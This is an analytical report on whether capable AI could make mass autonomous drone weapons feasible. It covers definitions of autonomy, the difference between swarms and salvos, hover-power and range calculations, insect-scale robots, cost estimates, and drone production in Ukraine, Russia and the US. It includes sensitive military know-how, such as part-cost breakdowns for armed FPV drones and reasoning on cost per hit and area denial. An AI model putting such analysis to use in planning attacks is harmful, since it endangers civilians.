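# Whether capable AI makes mass autonomous drone weapons feasible, and what follows for security

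## Drones, autonomy and swarms

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board, and an armed drone carries an explosive that it drops or crashes into a target. The small armed drones now common in war usually have a pilot, who sits some kilometres away and sees through the drone's camera. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades. The new possibility is having millions of them cheaply, and people disagree about how close that is and how much it depends on better artificial intelligence.

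Autonomy makes it easier to use drones in large numbers because it reduces the need for pilots. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies through its onboard camera, often only once. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the crew behind a single FPV strike at three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who gives the order. At that rate, flying a thousand drones at once would take several thousand people. Software could replace the pilot and perhaps the person watching the feeds. An autonomous force would need far fewer people per drone, but it would still need them for work such as fitting payloads and driving trucks.

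### Kinds of drone

The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates. Prices vary widely with the country, order size and onboard electronics.

| Kind | Size | Range | Rough price each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm-sized quadcopter (four rotors) | About 10 cm across, under 100 g | Hundreds of metres, for some minutes | Tens of dollars as a toy, far more as a military scout |
| Camera quadcopter | About 1 kg, fits in a backpack | Around 10 km | One to a few thousand dollars |
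| FPV drone | 20–40 cm across, a few kilograms loaded | About 10 km, sometimes 20 | Several hundred dollars |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | A few metres long, around 200 kg | Hundreds of kilometres to about 2,000 | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Uncrewed jet that flies alongside fighters | A small aircraft | Thousands of kilometres | Millions of dollars |

The last row is based on the Valkyrie, an American jet drone. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives its range as 3,000 miles and reports its maker's claim that each one costs $2–5 million. That is cheap for a warplane but too expensive to buy by the million. Talk of millions of drones therefore concerns the light, battery-powered, short-range machines in the upper rows.

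A one-way attack drone is one that is destroyed in its own attack. This includes most FPV drones, but the term usually refers to long-range drones, which are small propeller-driven aeroplanes that follow a route loaded before launch. One-way drones that circle over an area until a target appears are called loitering munitions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models across 16 countries.

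### Autonomy, one function at a time

People speak of a drone as autonomous or not, as if there were a single switch. In practice an attack involves several jobs, and engineers can automate any of them while leaving the others to a person:

- **Navigating** means getting from one place to another without a pilot's hand on the controls.
- **Recognising** means sorting what the sensors pick up into kinds of thing, such as a truck, a tree or a person.
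- **Choosing a target** means settling on this truck and no other.
- **Deciding to attack** means going ahead, or calling it off.
- **Coordinating** means adjusting to what the other drones are doing.

A long-range drone on a preset route navigates by itself but does not recognise targets. Terminal guidance automates part of the navigation and recognition. A person still chooses the target on a screen, but onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its flight, even if the radio link drops. The American firm Anduril's Altius drones can recognise targets and work as a team, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

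Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to search an area, detect an enemy radar and dive into it without an operator. It combined four of the five functions a generation before modern image recognition. It could do this because its target broadcasts a distinctive radio signal. A farmer on a tractor emits no such signal, and telling him from a soldier on a tractor is much harder. The significance of a report that a drone "finds its own targets" therefore depends on the type of target and the background against which the drone must detect it.

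### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual starting point is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons in the American forces. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This definition depends on the operator's role and hardly at all on how intelligent the machine is.

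In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a philosophical paper from November, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the "standard" view and note that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch hold versions of it. They object that it is too broad because it includes missile interceptors and landmines. Read literally, it might even include a chatbot that picks out foreigners online and sends them propaganda.

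A second family of definitions, which Lundgren and Wood call "demanding", sets a higher bar. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition to make that declaration true. They also criticise a 2022 proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, for whom an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood reply that a weapon that rewrites its rules in the field cannot go through the testing that the law of war requires, so the definition makes the whole class illegal before anyone has argued about it. This goes slightly too far, because Taddeo and Blanchard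 made the rule-changing optional, and a lot of ordinary software changes its internal state. But Lundgren and Wood are right to worry that a definition can settle in advance whether such weapons exist, or whether they could ever be legal.

Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which users add whatever their purpose requires. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The phrase "if working properly" is included so that the rules still cover a broken weapon. The additions specify which functions the machine performs alone, whether it is built to attack people or objects, and whether it operates in a swarm. For cheap drones in large numbers, these additions matter more than the base, because a machine that attacks only other drones and one that attacks people both satisfy the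 base definition, and nobody would want the same rules for both.

Governments have also disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons. A United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a description of them by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's statement in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained a clause under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Suppose a commander sends out ten thousand drones with the instruction to hit any truck in a district. Without such a clause, he could argue that a human had selected every target because he set the parameters, even though he chose no individual truck. Sari (2026) argues that people always narrow the pool of possible targets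 to some extent, so even a truly autonomous weapon does not do all the identifying and selecting, and a definition should concentrate on how operator and machine divide the work.

This difficulty arises in the American directive's rules for weapons classed as semi-autonomous, which may attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's article gives the example of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear under the directive whether the operator has selected those tanks.

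Sources disagree about whether the same drone counts as autonomous. According to a Just Security article, Russia's V2U can reportedly carry out an entire attack with no operator. CSIS says nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that takes a goal and works out the route, target and method itself, though it says the V2U has come closest. CSIS also calls the V2U "fully autonomous", so even specialists use these terms loosely. The disagreement is partly about what the V2U can do and partly about what counts as autonomy. Classification can also depend on how a drone is used. The Altius is semi-autonomous partly because of its owner's rules, so a government with a large stock of such drones might turn them into autonomous weapons by changing its procedures, with no new factory and little warning to outsiders.

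### Swarms, salvos and light shows

A swarm is a group of drones that adjust to one another in flight. *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) takes the idea from robotics, where the units of a swarm interact, share a goal and respond to their surroundings as a collective. A salvo is many drones launched together without that coordination. The two look much the same from the ground, and news reports often confuse them. For example, the drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria, which Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* compares to wind-up toys, followed fixed satellite coordinates and could neither cooperate nor leave their paths.

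Drone light shows cause the most confusion, because they are the largest formations most people have seen. At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, every drone flew a programmed pattern and none interacted with its neighbours. If a drone drops out of a light show, it leaves a hole in the picture, whereas in a swarm another drone would take over its task. Such shows are good evidence that a small crew can launch many drones and keep them from colliding over a prepared site, with clear satellite reception and nobody interfering. They are not evidence of how the drones would perform if someone jammed them or shot at them.

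*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, says current technology is best described as an arrangement between the two, in which one operator directs many drones through software. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably handle more than five vehicles. RUSI puts the figure today at about a hundred. These drones may reroute themselves when they meet jamming, but they still have little or no collective behaviour.

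Real swarming may not be needed for saturation, which means attacking with more drones than a defence can engage in the time available. Numbers and timing may be enough, and a salvo has both. Coordination mainly reduces waste, because fewer drones go after targets that others have already destroyed. RUSI mentions evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones, flown without good planning software, have been less efficient than smaller ones. However, Verbruggen pointed out that small, disposable drones have little power to spare for the computing, radios and sensors that a swarm needs. Her objection has weakened since 2021 because chips and cameras have become cheap enough, in RUSI's judgement, to use up like ammunition, but battery power remains a limit.

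### Three ways AI enters

"AI drones" can refer to narrow software on the drone, software that coordinates many drones, or capable AI that stays on the ground. Capable AI means general AI that can do most skilled intellectual work, including research, engineering and planning. The claim that mass autonomous weapons become feasible "once capable AI exists" means something different in each case.

The claim that capable AI would make mass autonomous drone weapons feasible is mostly out of date for onboard software. RUSI traces the key steps to 2015, when a faster method of detecting objects in images appeared and the chip maker Nvidia released a small computer that could run such programs aboard a drone. By late 2016, an American fighter jet had released about a hundred small drones in a demonstration that used those chips. Current versions of the chips process nearly ten times as much data.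 None of this required general intelligence. It is still unclear how often such software makes mistakes among smoke, camouflage and crowds, and capable AI might help there by writing and testing better versions.

Coordination is more a problem of scale. Some of the software can run on the drones themselves, while the rest runs at headquarters, where it merges sensor reports, assigns tasks and keeps aircraft out of each other's way. CSIS calls this headquarters layer "orchestration" and wants the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it, arguing that the choice of what to strike is moving there. Ukraine's Delta system already does much of this work with people in charge. But CSIS is considering hundreds or thousands of machines, and coordinating a million would be harder. Capable AI could plausibly take over the planning that now occupies a large staff, but the drones would still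 have to share a limited amount of radio spectrum.

In design and manufacture, the claim is that capable AI would speed up the work and widen who can take part. The AI would not need to run on the drones. It would do the work of engineers and production planners, such as writing flight software, adapting a design to the available parts and laying out an assembly line. This is the most speculative of the three claims, because the effect depends on what limits production now. If engineers are scarce, capable AI could relieve the shortage quickly, and would help a small state or an armed group more than a great power that already employs thousands of them. If batteries, motors or explosives are scarce, better designs would be ready sooner, but production would still have to wait for supplies.

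### A chain of conditions

For autonomous drones to change who can use force against whom, five things have to hold:

1. Somebody can make the drones in very large numbers, at a price they can bear.
2. The drones can fly and find their targets without pilots, outside a laboratory and in bad conditions.
3. They can coordinate, at least well enough not to waste themselves.
4. Enough of them get through the defences. Here the cost exchange counts as well, meaning what the defender spends to stop a drone compared with what the attacker spent on it.
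5. The attack serves a purpose that somebody actually has, and serves it better than the rifles, artillery or police they could use instead.

Mass production, autonomy and swarming each need separate evidence, because achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. A country may produce millions of drones, as Ukraine and Russia already do, but still need a pilot for nearly every one. A laboratory may fly a swarm of twenty drones that would be too expensive to build in large numbers.

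Some uses of drones don't require all five conditions to be fully met. The drone army that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned about would have to meet them all across a whole country and tell one citizen from another. Area denial, which means making land too dangerous to live on, cross or work without occupying it, requires much less. Drones used for this hardly need to coordinate, farmland seldom has air defences, and poor recognition is little handicap to an attacker who wants everybody gone. The people most exposed are those, such as farmers, who would lose their livelihood by leaving.

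## Calculations of size, energy and cost

A few calculations show how long a small drone can fly, how small an engineer could make it, and how much a very large number of drones would weigh and cost. They mostly concern whether someone could afford to make enough drones, but they also show limits on what each drone could do.

### Power needed to hover

A drone with rotors stays up by pushing air down. Call the speed of the air as it passes through the rotors v. Further down the air moves at twice that speed, because the work the rotors do each second must equal the kinetic energy the air gains each second. If the rotors sweep an area A and the air has density ρ, a mass of ρAv passes through every second and leaves at 2v, so the upward force is 2ρAv². In a hover this force equals the drone's weight, mg. Solving for v and multiplying by the weight gives the least power that can hold the drone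 up:

P = (mg)^1.5 / √(2ρA)

An unarmed 0.7 kg quadcopter with five-inch rotors is about the size of a small FPV drone. It weighs 6.9 newtons, its rotors sweep 0.051 square metres, and air at sea level has a density of about 1.2 kg per cubic metre. To hover, it has to move air through the rotors at 7.4 metres a second, which requires an ideal power of about 51 watts.

Real drones need roughly twice that. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) starts from the same formula and corrects it for losses. It estimates that typical propellers reach 50–70% of the ideal. For a well-matched motor it uses an efficiency of 75%, based on tests of 44 pairings of motor and propeller. Multiplying the two gives an overall efficiency between 37% and 53%. At 50%, the quadcopter draws about 100 watts and hovers for 18 minutes on a 30 watt-hour battery.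 At 45%, the middle of the range, it hovers for 16 minutes. If it flew at 10 metres a second for 18 minutes on the same power, it would cover just under 11 km, about as far as real FPV drones fly.

A bigger battery adds less hover time than one might expect, because the drone has to carry it. The stored energy grows in proportion to the battery's weight, but the power needed to hover grows with the drone's total weight raised to the exponent 1.5. *Flying batteries* (2019) shows that hover time peaks when the battery makes up two-thirds of the drone's weight, and a larger battery than that shortens the flight. Suppose the 30 watt-hour pack is a quarter of the quadcopter's weight. Reaching the peak would take a pack six times as heavy, which would bring the whole drone to about 1.6 kg. If its motors could lift that weight, it would hover for 32 minutes.

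According to *Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (2026), a given multirotor flying at its most economical speed uses energy per metre in proportion to its mass. Its range therefore depends on the battery's share of the weight. If that share is one-quarter, adding cells can increase the range by at most a factor of four, which is not enough to take a quadcopter from 11 km to 100 km.

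### Shrinking the drone

In theory, smaller drones need less power per kilogram to hover. Suppose an engineer shrinks the quadcopter to a tenth of its length and keeps its proportions. It weighs a thousandth as much, 0.7 grams, but its rotors have a hundredth of the area, so each gram has ten times as much rotor area to support it. By the formula, power per kilogram is proportional to the sixth root of mass, so it falls by a factor of 3.2, from 73 watts per kilogram to 23 in the ideal case. If the efficiency and the battery were no worse, the tiny drone would hover for nearly an hour.

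In simulations from *Dipteran flight diversity is shaped by aerodynamic constraints, scaling, and evolutionary trade-offs*, power per unit of weight roughly follows this sixth-root rule in larger flies but levels off below about two milligrams, where the air's viscosity matters more.

Small flying machines do much worse than flies. Air behaves like a thicker fluid around a small, slow blade, so the blade produces more drag for the lift it gets. *Development of a solar powered multirotor micro aerial vehicle* notes that electric motors also tend to lose efficiency as they shrink. *Energy efficient perching and takeoff of a miniature rotorcraft* reports that these effects together reduce flight time to a couple of minutes for drones under 100 grams.

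Some drone parts are hard to shrink. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) reports that the servos, control board and battery could not be scaled down in proportion to the wings. The robot weighs only 26 grams but has a wingspan of about 60 cm.

Small drones also struggle in wind. At a fixed tilt, a drone's speed depends on its weight and the area it presents to the air, so the quadcopter shrunk tenfold would fly about three times slower. If the original flew at 10 metres a second, the small one would fly at about three and could not make headway against a light breeze.

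### Robots the size of insects

*An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built at China's National University of Defense Technology. It weighs 984 milligrams, including a 350-milligram battery, and measures 6.8 cm across. Ceramic strips that bend under a high voltage flap its wings 88 times a second. It flew for more than four minutes on its own battery. Earlier flapping-wing robots weighing under a gram either used an external power source or came down within about a second.

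The robot achieved the four minutes in its simplest mode, rising and then hovering against the laboratory ceiling. Using its sensor to hold a chosen height raised its power use from about 400 milliwatts to 634, which the battery could sustain for about two minutes. A damper above the wings keeps it upright without any computing. It takes commands by Bluetooth, its heading drifts continuously, and it cannot navigate.

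The other robot has better control but no battery. In *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing*, Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) at MIT, working with Cornell, put motion sensors and a small processor on a 1.29-gram machine. With everything except power on board, it hovered for ten seconds and stayed within a few centimetres of its target. In a 30-second flight it passed obstacles and landed on a sunflower, but a person steered it with a joystick and a separate computer did the calculations. In November, Zewe (2026) reported in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* that the robot still drew its power from outside. Hsiao's team estimate that a battery and its electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams, roughly doubling the weight.

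The smallest machine they could name with fully autonomous sensing and computing was an 18-gram quadcopter from 2021. Lighter robots exist, but they depend on their surroundings to fly. The 21-milligram robot in Sui, Yue and colleagues' *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots* is less than a centimetre across and flies only inside an alternating magnetic field. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots*, a 2026 review, mentions a 4.21-gram craft that stays up on natural sunlight and an earlier insect-sized one that needed light about three times as strong as sunlight.

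Dividing power by mass shows how far the two flapping robots are from the theory.

| Machine | Mass | Electrical power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter in the example, 50% efficient | 700 g | 102 W | About 150 |
| The same quadcopter shrunk tenfold, on paper | 0.7 g | 0.03 W | About 46 |
| Lu and colleagues, simplest mode | 0.98 g | 0.40 W | About 410 |
| Lu and colleagues, holding height | 0.98 g | 0.63 W | About 640 |
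| Hsiao and colleagues | 1.29 g | 2.16 W | About 1,700 |

The robots use between nine and 36 times as much power per kilogram as the calculated figure for the shrunken quadcopter. Lu's robot needs a circuit to raise the battery's 3.7 volts to more than 200 for the wings, and that circuit loses over half the energy. The battery stores about 106 watt-hours per kilogram, less than half as much as a good phone battery. These are engineering losses, and insects show that a flyer of this size can do far better. If capable AI improves any number in this section by a large factor, it will probably be one of these.

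### One drone for every person

The best-known cost estimate is a deliberately rough one from *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), in which the risk researcher Alexey Turchin asked whether drones could ever threaten humanity as a whole. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and allowed one drone per person. At 30 dollars each, the price of the cheapest camera drones on the Chinese wholesale site Alibaba, the total was 300 billion dollars. The estimate assumes that every drone works perfectly and that nobody defends against them, and it leaves out the cost of bringing them within range. Turchin concluded that drones were not such a threat in 2018, then asked what would have to change for them to become one.

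He assumed that a superpower would spend at most about 100 billion dollars on a single weapon, based on programmes such as America's new missile submarines. That allows up to 10 dollars a drone. He thought one dollar was achievable, using a rule of thumb that making a thousand times as many of something cuts its unit cost sevenfold, or about 18% for each doubling. He started from the price of a 20-dollar toy. But such toys are already mass-produced, so their price already includes much of the saving he wanted to apply.

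Turchin lists four conditions for drones to become a global catastrophic risk:

1. General AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and cheap manufacturing.
2. Drones cost less than a dollar each. (Elsewhere in the paper he allows 10.)
3. Defences lag behind.
4. Countries are hostile enough to build swarms as strategic weapons for use against civilians.

Even so, he put the chance of drones alone causing human extinction at about 1%. He thought they were much more likely to add to the damage of a world war.

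Turchin's price condition has not been met. Thirty dollars still buys a toy that a person flies by remote control, while a drone that can cross several kilometres of open country costs hundreds of dollars. Turchin also thought manufacturers might be able to make tens of billions of small military drones during the 2020s, but so far the largest producers make millions.

He was closer on computing. In 2018 the nearest existing system to what he had in mind was a self-driving car's computer, which weighed kilograms and drew about 500 watts, five times what the example quadcopter needs to fly. He hoped for a 10,000-fold cut, to 50 milliwatts, and expected a suitable chip to take at least five to ten years. Drones now carry computers that recognise objects, and one that draws ten watts would shorten the quadcopter's flight time by less than a tenth. At the smallest sizes, the condition is only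 partly met. The electronics on the MIT robot use 120 milliwatts and keep it stable and on course, but they do not recognise anything.

Turchin's first condition runs against the claim that capable AI makes mass drone weapons feasible. Turchin expected general AI, if it came soon, to lead to superintelligence, which would matter far more than drone armies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) see the same event as the start of the danger, because AI that can do research speeds up technology and industry, and vast drone armies become one of the things a country could build. The disagreement depends on how much time passes between AI that can design and run factories and AI that makes such armies irrelevant. If only months pass, there may be no time to build the factories, but if a decade passes, Turchin's first condition stops mattering and the outcome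 depends on the price of the drones and the defences against them.

### Would they fit in a hangar?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that one insect-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, but this rests on an arithmetic error. In a footnote, they allow each drone a box of 4 × 4 × 2 cm, about the size of a large beetle, and give its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. The 10 billion drones they assume would therefore take up 320,000 cubic metres, not 160,000. That is more than the volume of their hangar, which measures 76 × 180 × 19 metres, or about 260,000 cubic metres.

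They had rounded the population up, however. For 8.2 billion people, the boxes would fill about 131,000 cubic metres using the mistaken volume and about 262,000 using the correct one. The correct total is 1% more than the hangar holds, even with no gaps between the boxes. The boxes would therefore not quite fit in the chosen hangar, but they would fit in a slightly larger one. A former airship hangar south of Berlin encloses more than five million cubic metres. The estimate is still roughly right about size despite the error.

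The assumed drone is a bigger problem, since nobody has built it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that engineers can already make agile winged drones the size of a bumblebee. This is true of the wings and body, but the robot they cite, an earlier one from the MIT group, relied on outside equipment for its power, sensing and computing. The nearest real machine with a battery was built by Lu and colleagues. With its damper it would need a box about 7 cm on each side, ten times the assumed volume, so 8.2 billion of them would fill about ten of the hangars. That is still not many hangars, but the drones would fly for four minutes and could not find a person or a door.

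MacAskill and Moorhouse infer from the small volume of the finished drones that somebody could build such a force quickly and in secret, but the volume is weak evidence for that. Manufacturers ship about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, so an industry of that size would need nearly seven years to make eight billion drones. The factories and their orders for parts would be hard to hide, unless AI had already expanded industry so much that nobody noticed the addition.

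### A million ordinary drones

A million quadcopters like the one in the example are a less exotic and more worrying case. Together they would weigh 700 tonnes. Packed in boxes of 30 × 30 × 10 cm, they would take up 9,000 cubic metres, about a thirtieth of that hangar. Their batteries would hold 30 megawatt-hours, as much as those of about 500 electric cars. At 500 dollars each, they would cost half a billion dollars. Each of these figures is within reach of a middle-sized country without a breakthrough in AI or anything else.

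The totals understate the difficulty of keeping that many drones ready, because lithium batteries lose charge and age in storage. If each battery needs recharging twice a year, a million drones would need about 5,500 recharges a day. Eight billion would need about 45 million a day, which only a largely automated storage facility could manage. Turchin noted that a phone can work for years, but that a drone's moving parts may fail sooner.

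Weather and faults further reduce the drones' range and raise their cost. A quadcopter flying at 10 metres a second into a headwind of 5 metres a second covers half the ground, so its range falls from 11 km to between 5 and 6 km. Whether drones fail because of a bad motor, rain or a working defence, the cost of each success is inversely proportional to the share that succeed. If only one in ten succeeded, Turchin's figure of 300 billion dollars would become three trillion, roughly what all the world's armed forces spend in a year.

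For a distant attacker, the largest omitted cost comes from the drones' short range. Turchin put the flight time of small drones at ten minutes and their range at one or two kilometres, and he expected that carrying them within range of the target would cost more than the drones themselves. An attacker a few kilometres away avoids almost all of this cost. The calculations are therefore least reassuring for people who live and farm beside a front line or a hostile border.

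## Production records and supply chains

Ukraine now appears to make a million small drones every five or six weeks. The reliability of that estimate depends on whether it is based on plans, orders, deliveries or factory capacity. Wartime officials quote all four in much the same way, and newspapers often report them all as production.

### Ukraine's millions

Ukrainian officials say the country made roughly 300,000 drones in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. *Small Unmanned Aerial Systems Production by the Millions* (Gonzalez, Rhodes and Bert, 2025), a US Naval Postgraduate School study, gives a forecast of more than four million for 2025. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine makes 10 million a year and plans to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*).

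A month earlier, Zelensky had described the 10 million as what Ukraine was due to make by the end of 2026, so it is not yet a full year's total. His interview was covered by the Ukrainian news site bigmir)net in *Зеленський анонсував виготовлення 10 млн дронів* (2026). РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives a late-November estimate of 8–9 million FPV drones for the year, which would be consistent with 10 million drones of all kinds. The American officials who buy small drones were using a figure of five to six million "similar drones", according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, but that figure dates from the spring and may cover fewer types. Even the lowest of these figures is more than fifteen times the output of 2023.

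The defence ministry's figures cover only drones bought by its procurement agency. Powers (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same months of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is wrong because these are one agency's deliveries, not national production, and because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%. Multiplying the 2025 total of four million by 3.7 would not give a reliable figure for 2026, because army units and charities also buy drones and the agency's share of purchases may have grown.

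Nearly all of these drones are short-range. On 28 August Zelensky said that Ukraine was averaging 300 long-range drones a day and wanted 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant drones built or launched, but the two figures may be close, since an analyst had counted 237 launches a day in April. Three hundred a day is about 110,000 a year, roughly 1% of the overall total.

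### Russia and China

Figures for Russia come mostly from Ukrainian intelligence or Russian ministers, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Gonzalez and colleagues put production in 2023 at 140,000 drones. Denis Manturov, a Russian deputy prime minister, has since said that companies can make 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as they made in a month in 2023. The English account of his remark, *Russia's 15,000-Daily Drone Output Redefines Modern Warfare* (Cassie B., 2026), is on a survivalist website and is poor evidence by itself. His monthly figure implies 180,000 drones for 2023, which is at least consistent with the figure from Gonzalez and colleagues. If Manturov's daily figure is right, Russia can make about 5.5 million a year.

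Russia's plans, orders and output for long-range drones differ widely. In January 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, warned that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day, according to *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу* (Литвин, 2026). By October Ukrainian intelligence put the year's order at just over 100,000, or about 275 a day, according to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). Leaked documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom imply that output is lower still. They describe a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78% by 2029, according to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026). That implies a starting output of about 36,000 a year. The order may be larger because it includes decoys and other types that the documents leave out.

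Russia is also stockpiling drones and moving to faster models. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts the reserve at about 10,000 propeller-driven drones and the output of jet-powered ones at 2,000 a month. Zelensky says Russian documents show a 2027 budget of $12 billion for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). That sum would buy 24 million FPV drones at $500 each.

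China makes more drones than any other country, but most are civilian, and no reliable public count exists of its small military drones. Gonzalez and colleagues put China's share of world drone production at 70–80%. US Senator Roger Wicker put its share of the non-military small-drone market at more than 90%, according to DroneXL (2026). Owners in China registered 608,000 new drones in the first half of 2024, but that figure excludes exports and military purchases.

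### The American programme

The United States publishes the best production records and has the smallest numbers. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced Drone Dominance, a plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 one-way attack drones over two years. The price per drone was to fall from $5,000 to $2,300 as orders grew, according to *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025). The Pentagon has since cut the target to "over 200,000" drones by 2027. By June 2026 the target price had risen to about $3,000, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

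Each phase of the programme begins with a contest, called a Gauntlet, in which soldiers fly the competing drones, and the makers of the best ones then get orders. Officials say they ordered about 30,000 drones after the first contest, but the programme's public tracker showed an order of 22,320 in late August, as Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. The firms had delivered 13,440 of those after more than five months, although the schedule allowed four and a half. Only three of the eleven firms had finished, and inspectors had not yet accepted some of the drones. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more from the winners of the second contest, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*.

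On a yearly basis the figures compare as follows.

| Country | Drones per year | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all kinds | 10 million | Rate stated by the president, earlier a plan for 2026 |
| Ukraine, long-range | 110,000 | Stated average, either built or launched |
| Russia, FPV | 5.5 million | Capacity stated by a minister |
| Russia, long-range | Over 100,000 | Order, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
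| United States, largest approved maker | 48,000 | Capacity in 2025, from Gonzalez and colleagues |
| United States, Drone Dominance | About 29,000 | Deliveries from March to August 2026, scaled up |

### What the money buys

Gonzalez and colleagues put the cost of an armed Ukrainian FPV drone at $500 or less. Hobby-shop prices for comparable parts suggest roughly this division:

| Part | Rough cost |
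|---|---|
| Four motors and propellers | $90 |
| Battery | $70 |
| Flight controller and motor electronics | $80 |
| Camera and radio equipment | $90 |
| Frame | $30 |
| Explosive charge, assembly and the maker's margin | $140 |

No single part dominates, so a breakthrough in one of them would not make the drone much cheaper. Free batteries would save 14%.

An onboard module for terminal guidance can add a little to a drone's price or multiply it. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the firm Auterion about $50 million for 33,000 modules for Ukraine, or around $1,500 each. Ukrainian firms have sold simpler ones for about $100. Buyers care about the cost per hit. A $100 module on a $500 drone pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a fifth, say from 30% to over 36%, while a $1,500 module would have to quadruple the hit rate to break even.

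American drones cost far more than Ukrainian ones. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) lists the Pentagon's fixed prices for the second phase: $4,500 for a long-range drone, $3,500 for a close-quarters drone and $3,250 for each munition. An armed drone therefore costs 13 to 16 times the Ukrainian price, although the American price also covers spares, training and a set of ground equipment for every twenty drones. The Pentagon pays makers nothing extra for software that locks on to a target, but including it improves their chances in the competition.

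Cheaper American drones exist. The Marine Corps paid about $2,125 each for some 8,000 small FPV drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. The figures in Gonzalez and colleagues imply a much higher price, about $40,000, for a Skydio X10, a reusable scout drone.

### Chinese motors, magnets, batteries and cameras

Roblin blames the late American deliveries on a shortage of parts, not of money or effort. American law bars the military from using many Chinese components, and other countries do not make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips to replace them. The second phase also required motors and batteries to come from allied or other permitted countries. A framework for later phases also covers magnets, circuit boards, semiconductors and germanium, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*.

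Gonzalez and colleagues cite Ukraine as a country that has escaped this dependence, writing that it makes its own frames, flight controllers, radio controls and the boards that set off the charge. Roblin attributes Ukraine's and Russia's millions of drones to cheap Chinese parts. Both can be right, because the list of Ukrainian parts leaves out motors, battery cells and camera sensors. A workshop that can cut frames and assemble circuit boards cannot easily make motor magnets or battery cells, which need refined metals and large specialised plants.

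Magnets are probably the hardest part to replace. Small drone motors use strong magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Since April 2025, China has required export licences for several other rare earths, including two that help such magnets withstand heat, and for magnets containing them. It had already restricted exports of some drone engines and thermal cameras in 2023 and of more drone parts in 2024. It has also restricted exports of germanium, a material used in thermal camera lenses.

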